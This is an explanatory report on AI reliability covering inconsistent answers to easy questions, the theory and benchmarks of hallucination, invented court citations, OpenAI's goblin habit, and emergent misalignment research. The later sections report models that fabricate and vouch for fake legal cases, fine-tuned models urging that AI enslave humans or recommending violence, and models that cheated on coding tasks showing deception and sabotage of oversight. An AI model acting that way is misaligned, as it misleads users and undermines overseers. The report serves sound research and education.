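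These figures probably overstate the problem for current models. Both commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with very little step-by-step working before answering. Romanou and colleagues asked each question only once, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation between runs. But an AI paraphrase may be tidier than what a person would type, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. Letting Claude work step by step made it more accurate but reduced the damage from misspelled and badly spaced questions only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

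A company that tests its chatbot with carefully typed questions therefore tends to overestimate how well the chatbot serves someone typing quickly on a phone.

### Easy questions with sixteen chances to fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested both repetition and rewording. The team at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. In one family, a question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The other three ask about the colours of other letters in similar pictures. More than half of the families involve images.

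The questions are not a fair sample of what people ask. The team kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong and at least three of four people got it right. It also required that at least one model fail on the variants. The people answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, without calculators or other aids.

In November 2026 the researchers reported results for 18 models, each of which answered every question six times at its normal settings. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, more often than the people were. They averaged 86% on a stricter score, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

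The team estimated this stricter score from the six answers. If $c$ of the six were correct, the chance that four chosen at random are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

where $\binom{6}{4} = 15$ is the number of ways to choose four answers out of six. The result is 1 if all six answers were correct, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and 0 otherwise. The team multiplied the results for the four questions in each family, then averaged over all 136 families.

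Suppose a family has four questions, and a model is asked each one six times. It answers three of them correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times. It has made one mistake in 24 answers, so its accuracy on single tries is 95.8%. Its consistency score for that family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on four tries at one question | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
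|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Part of the drop from left to right is expected, since any model that makes mistakes will make more of them in 16 tries than in one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its accuracy of 97.8% would have led to a score of about 70% in the last column. It scored 92.4% because it kept getting the same questions wrong. On nearly every question, it was either right every time or wrong every time, so removing the randomness from its answers would fix very few of its mistakes.

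Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family, but different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions together had 11 wrong answers. A tester who had tried only those three would have concluded that most of the models could do the task.

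About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI model classified the errors, but a second model from another company produced almost the same share. Many wrong answers were close, such as a count that was off by one. More reasoning before answering helped much less with pictures than with text. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

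### What has changed since 2024

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), the best-known earlier study of errors on easy questions, found worse results. It compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, each with 15 natural phrasings. The researchers also asked people how hard they expected the questions to be.

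Larger models and models with more post-training gave more correct answers overall, but most of the gains came on harder questions. Rewording a question affected models with post-training less. Models made more errors on questions that people find harder, but they also made some on easy ones, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed at "3913 + 92 =". The earliest models were so bad at addition that nobody relied on them for it.

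Later models avoided fewer questions, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided one. Early models often responded without answering the question, while later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even on questions they recognised as difficult.

Zhou and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering. The 2026 results overturn part of the old finding for the best of these models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% for consistency on 40 families of mathematical and rule-following questions, even though the Google team had picked questions that tripped up earlier models. Consistency on the whole exam also rose quickly within 2026, from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Simple text problems are becoming the kind of safe range that Zhou and colleagues could not find.

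That safe range depends on a setting that the customer may not see or control. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency on the same 40 families fell to 57.2% with its reasoning set to low. A company that lowers the setting to save money or time could bring back errors that its customers no longer expect.

People's sense of difficulty may also have become a worse guide to which questions models get wrong. In the Google study, people made the fewest mistakes on pictures and the most on mathematics and rule-following, while the models did the reverse. This doesn't directly contradict Zhou and colleagues' 2024 result, because they compared easy and hard questions of the same kind, whereas the Google study compared different kinds of easy question. But a customer who can easily count the mugs in a photograph may reasonably assume that the chatbot can too.

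When models are wrong, they still usually give a definite answer. Kelly and colleagues found that they declined to commit to one in only 4% of these cases. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered an alternative on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often models expressed doubt in correct answers, so it is unclear whether a user should treat doubt as a warning.

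## Invented birthdays and court cases

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin by asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Random sampling can explain why the three dates differed, but not why the model never answered "I don't know". When the researchers asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, all wrong. ChatGPT gave the correct university, Carnegie Mellon, but DeepSeek gave Harvard and a date four years too late. All three titles were plausible for a dissertation on machine learning. Researchers call such statements, plausible but false and presented as fact, hallucinations.

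### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

A model that writes only valid statements must in effect have rejected all the invalid ones, so writing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove a formal version of this idea.

They take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid statements, $V$, and errors, $E$. Then they set a judging test. Half of it consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half consists of errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts as calling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. The theorem links its mistakes as a judge to its mistakes as a writer:

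$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
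- $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Take all the statements with a probability above $1/|E|$ and add up their probabilities. The difference between this sum and the share of real text that those statements make up is $\delta$.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$ and will write it at least that often, while the error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. If the model rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement a low probability. A well-calibrated model gives its low-probability statements, taken together, the same probability they have in real text. The valid ones can hold at most $1/|E|$ each, so most of that probability has to go to errors.

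A simple example is the birthday of one person who never appears in the training text. Leaving "I don't know" aside, there is one valid date and there are 364 errors. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies all 365 dates as errors. It is right about every error and wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. By the theorem, the model will name a wrong date at least $1 - 1/364$ of the time, or 99.7%. The actual figure, 364/365, also rounds to 99.7%.

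Calibration means the same here as in weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because, if $\delta$ were large, scaling the model's higher probabilities up or down would lower the loss, and training favors such changes. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training, which is consistent with this explanation.

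The proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements, so false text on the internet cannot fully explain hallucinations. The proof also explains why models seldom make spelling mistakes, since spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares stating people's birthdays to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' dates of birth. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

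### Facts that appear only once

How often a model can be expected to invent birthdays depends on how many were missing from its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, estimated the number missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, who counted the items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample leaves out.

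Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. Kalai and colleagues call this 20% share the singleton rate. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the same sources would give birthdays missing from the first collection. The model can only guess at those birthdays, and nearly every guess will be wrong. A pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

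The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving a minimum of 18%. With only a million examples, the minimum would be below 8%, so the 20% figure applies to very large collections.

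Under the theorem, a model could memorise all 20 million of those one-off birthdays and still give wrong birthdays for people it never saw. The theorem also assumes that users ask about the same mix of people as the training text covers, so users who ask mostly about celebrities will meet fewer invented birthdays. Country capitals all appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

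Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for any number of such answers. *Innovation* (2026) later refined the claim by separating whether a calibrated model must hallucinate from how often, and it gives a nearly exact condition for when it must.

Some hallucinations have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials, although the word has only one. It processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which represent its letters poorly. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, counted correctly.

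### Exams that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has no chance. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

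OpenAI illustrates the effect by comparing two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show scores per 100 questions, calculated from OpenAI's figures under two scoring rules.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 22 | 24 |
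| Score with 3 points off per error | −56 | −201 |

Ranked by accuracy, the older o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose to put a penalty for errors into the well-known tests and to state it in each question. The instructions name a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the later version corrects.) If a model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

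$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is more than 75%. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in the revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if its two answers disagree. With the safeguard, all four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a company seeking a high rank would leave the safeguard out. When the researchers announced a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer,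 the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question.

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the announced penalty was 3 or 9 points. They declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely, and would have scored higher by never answering. Stating the rule in the question was therefore no substitute for training models to follow it. The safeguard would probably have caught Kalai's three birthdays, but it lets through any error that a model repeats.

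### A database that never guesses

Since a model can decline to answer, Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a system that would have none, made up of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold, because that question is in its database, and it can work out 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

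This is a rule-based system, like the refund bot with its fallback reply, and a wrong entry would be just as easy to find and correct.

The system cannot do nearly everything that people use language models for, such as drafting a letter, summarising a report or answering a question that nobody foresaw. If it accepts only exact wording, it will also fail on "whats golds symbol", but looser matching would lead to the same mix-ups as in scripted chatbots.

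The database can avoid errors without contradicting the theorem because it predicts text very badly, so its $\delta$ is very large. A model cannot both imitate its training text well and avoid all errors. Kalai and colleagues cite related proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text. Useful products lie between the database and the pretrained model, and developers can move them toward the database by training them to decline to answer more often.

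### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The best recent figures come from a test that penalises guessing. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, ranks models by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025.

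By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. The table compares it with the most accurate models on two earlier versions of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* from April 2026 and from the autumn. The last column shows, of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the share it answered wrong rather than partially or not at all.

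| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong answers among those not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn) | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by two thirds in eight months, even though in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most of the fall came from models answering more questions correctly. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't give the correct answer, it still gives a wrong answer rather than no answer more than half the time.

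Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate at 4%, so they can be wrong on at most 4% of all questions. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With 3 points off for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 points per 100 questions. A model with Gemini's 4% rate would match that by getting just under half of the questions right. With 9 points off, Claude would score about −29, which is worse than the zero it would get for answering nothing, though it might decline more often if told about the penalty.

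### Disputes about the theory

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucinations on all possible inputs. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer. That definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, so the proof does not contradict the database example. It shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept. A model could not find the answers to some questions, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public.

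Models often hallucinate even when they assign substantial probability to the correct answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) measured that probability at the moment models produced a false answer, counting different wordings of the correct one together. In models with post-training, between 16% and 47% of hallucinations were of this kind, and the share rose with the size of the model. One possible cause is that the correct answer's probability is split among several wordings. If three wordings of the right answer have 15% each and a single wrong answer has 30%, a program that always takes the most probable option will give the wrong answer, although the right one has 45% in total.

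One-off facts cannot explain these cases, and neither can test scoring, since a test that counts only correct answers would reward the model for choosing the right one. The paper attributes them to post-training, which concentrates a model's probability on fewer options. This agrees with part of the theory, since Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, that post-training destroys calibration when it treats "I don't know" as an error. But the finding means that better scoring would leave some hallucinations in place. There is some hope of correcting them, because a model that already has the right answer needs no new knowledge to give it.

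The claim about exams is an argument from incentives. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores, but they did not train two models under different scoring rules and compare how much each guessed. Gemini 4's low rate shows that a developer can produce a model that seldom guesses while most tests still reward guessing. Scoring is also beginning to change. In its test of legal work, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement.

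Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that learns to be careful when a question includes a penalty for wrong answers may still guess when a user doesn't mention one.

Many companies hope to avoid the problem by letting models search documents before they answer. This helps, but the model may still guess when the search finds nothing useful. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of cases for legal research tools that work this way. Those tools are older than the models in the table above.

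### Court cases that never happened

The first famous example of the harm came from lawyers in a New York case. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight in 2019. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. In March 2023 Mata's lawyers filed a brief citing several earlier decisions that supported his case, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had found them with ChatGPT.

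Avianca's lawyers could not find most of the decisions. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. The supposed Varghese opinion began as a claim over a man's death and turned into one over a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It answered that it was, and that the other cases were in reputable legal databases.

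Castel found that six of the decisions were fake. In June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whom ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake decisions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's reminder that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

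Kalai and colleagues think the theorem about one-off facts does not explain made-up references in general. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as catalogues, reading lists and other works, so few of them are one-offs. Kalai and colleagues instead blame the way a neural network stores titles, which is less reliable than a database. The same probably goes for court decisions that later judges cite. A model learns the form of a citation very well, with two names, a volume, a page, a court and a year, but can fill it with parts that do not belong together. Schwartz's check failed because he asked the model that had made the mistake whether the case was real.

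Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. His collection had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 on November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). About two thirds of the cases come from the United States, where court records are easier to search. Most involve people who represent themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer.

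The numbers now seem to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and, as of late November, 117 in the fourth. He attributes the decline to better models and does not consider the problem major. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. His database also leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, because he generally includes a filing only if a court found or implied that it relied on hallucinated material.

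The consequences vary widely. Judges only warned many people who represented themselves, but in April 2026 an Iowa appeals court refused to consider the arguments of one who had cited two invented cases, because those arguments had no valid authority behind them. A New York lawyer lost the whole case as a punishment and must pay nearly 39,000 dollars to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. ChatGPT can also invent evidence. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

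Some invented citations have ended up in rulings. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia set aside a trial court's order in Hannah Payne's case. Charlotin's entry on the case lists two invented and two misdescribed precedents, and it lists both the prosecutor and the judge as AI users. The penalties included a six-month ban on appearing before the Supreme Court. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four nonexistent decisions and a nonexistent scholarly work.

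A database search catches most invented citations, because it returns nothing for a case that never happened. Free Law Project, the American nonprofit that Hicks writes for, offers free tools that check AI's legal work against real court records. A search helps less when the case is real but the model has misdescribed the ruling, because someone then has to read the decision.

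## Goblins in ChatGPT: training for one style that spread to others

Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit amused some users, annoyed others and did no known harm. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI traced much of it to one reward signal.

### From a complaint to a reward signal

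After GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the chatbot's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. Some users had noticed the creatures well before GPT-5.1, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, so the new model may have strengthened an existing habit.

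Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI checked which responses mentioned them. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

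The system prompt for Nerdy accounted for some of this, since it instructed the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. But mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses reward signals. They had it compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the comparison was within each task, easier tasks can't explain the higher scores.

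OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, or why the signal favoured goblins in particular. Creature metaphors may be an easy way to sound playful.

### How the goblins left the Nerdy setting

If a programmer had written the habit as a rule that added a goblin when the user had chosen the Nerdy personality, users of other personalities would never have seen one, and deleting the rule would have removed them all.

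OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But training with that reward changed the model's weights, which ChatGPT uses for every personality, so it could also change responses given without the Nerdy prompt.

To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The softmax formula may explain this. Suppose training raises the score of the token "goblin" by 1, whatever the prompt. At temperature 1, this multiplies the probability of a rare token by about $e$, or 2.7. With the Nerdy prompt, a 1% chance of "goblin" at a given point in a reply would become about 2.7%. Without it, a 0.01% chance would become about 0.027%. Users without the prompt would still see far fewer goblins, but the number would grow by the same proportion. A real network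 is more complicated than this, and OpenAI did not measure the scores of single tokens.

The model's own writing then gave the habit a second way to spread. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the replies that the model writes during training.
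4. Developers reuse some of those replies in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
5. The model uses the word even more readily, and its next replies contain more of it.

From step 4 on, the habit can continue without the Nerdy reward, because a model that imitates an example picks up its odd words along with its useful content. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how trained habits carry over to other contexts, created such examples on purpose by telling a small Qwen model to be a nerdy mentor and to mention a goblin in every answer. When a user asked for the time in Perth, the reply mentioned "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

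OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

The evidence is strong but circumstantial. OpenAI did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown how many of the goblins came from that reward. The sightings before GPT-5.1 suggest that some had another source.

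### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

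OpenAI employees noticed the habit in Codex at once, and the company added an instruction to its prompt not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The public learned of the instruction in April, when OpenAI posted the prompt online with the instruction in it twice. OpenAI then published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. The goblins can return when it is removed because it did not change the model's weights.

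### Insecure code and hostile answers

OpenAI had to work backwards from the goblins to their cause. In the insecure-code experiment, first reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues started with the training and then looked at its effects, and the behavior that spread was much nastier. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for ordinary help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without warning the user.

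*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, describes a fine-tuned model that wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Other answers told users to electrocute themselves or recommended violence as a way to make quick money. The effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, also appeared in a Qwen model.

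Two control experiments, described by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional misalignment*, help to narrow down the cause.

| User's request in the training examples | Assistant's code | Harmful answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding help | Insecure, with no warning | Yes |
| Ordinary coding help | Secure | No broad effect |
| Insecure code for a stated legitimate purpose, such as teaching | Insecure | No broad effect |

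The second row rules out coding practice as the cause. The third row uses the same insecure code as the first, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intent made the difference. An assistant that gives a teacher flawed code for a lesson is being helpful, but giving the same code to an unsuspecting user seems malicious.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. But Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Another AI model judged the answers, and an answer counted only if it was both badly misaligned and reasonably coherent.

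OpenAI's researchers soon found the same effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to get money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, although a reviewer would be less likely to notice the errors.

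They also got the effect from reward signals alone, which is closer to the goblin case. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, with a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers. The model had no text to imitate, but it still became misaligned on other subjects. In a more realistic test, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they showed more deception and sabotage of oversight.

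### Why a lesson about code spreads

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including villains. A villain might write insecure code with no warning, so they suggest that training on such code makes the model more likely to act like a villain in other contexts too. To test this, they used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening the pattern in an ordinary GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

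Nadaf found something similar in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. He located a persona pattern in the model before any harmful training, then blocked it while the model trained on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. However, blocking the persona pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. When Nadaf repeated the original code experiment on this model, the version trained on insecure code meant for teaching gave at least as many harmful answers as the version trained on unexplained insecure code. The difference between the two versions in the original experiment may therefore not hold for smaller models.

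Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the villain explanation. They used the network's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the training examples. After training, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm (−1 would be a perfect relationship). A model that had only been told to act evil showed no such pattern. Training examples written as code had, on average, about half the effect of examples with the same content written as advice.

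Both explanations could be true, since a model could have learned to imitate a villain and do so mostly in conversations that resemble its training examples. But Li and colleagues found that the internal pattern for misalignment differed between training sets. Removing the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse. This is hard to explain if all the models learned to imitate the same villain.

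Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as a model learned its narrow examples better. When they trained models on real chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, the answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. In November, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, still described the cause as contested, because each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods. They trained eight models on 13 datasets under the same conditions and found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

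### Repairs that pass the test

On an optimistic view, developers can trace such effects and undo them. OpenAI traced the source of the goblins. Its *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that an emergently misaligned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the researchers' test after further training on just 120 examples of secure code.

Some quick repairs may work more because of the training examples' form than their content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once largely because of the length of the replies. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

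Dubiński and colleagues found a more worrying problem when they trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers on the standard test. It replied normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers saw the same thing when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned under normal conditions, but 22.3% were when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code.

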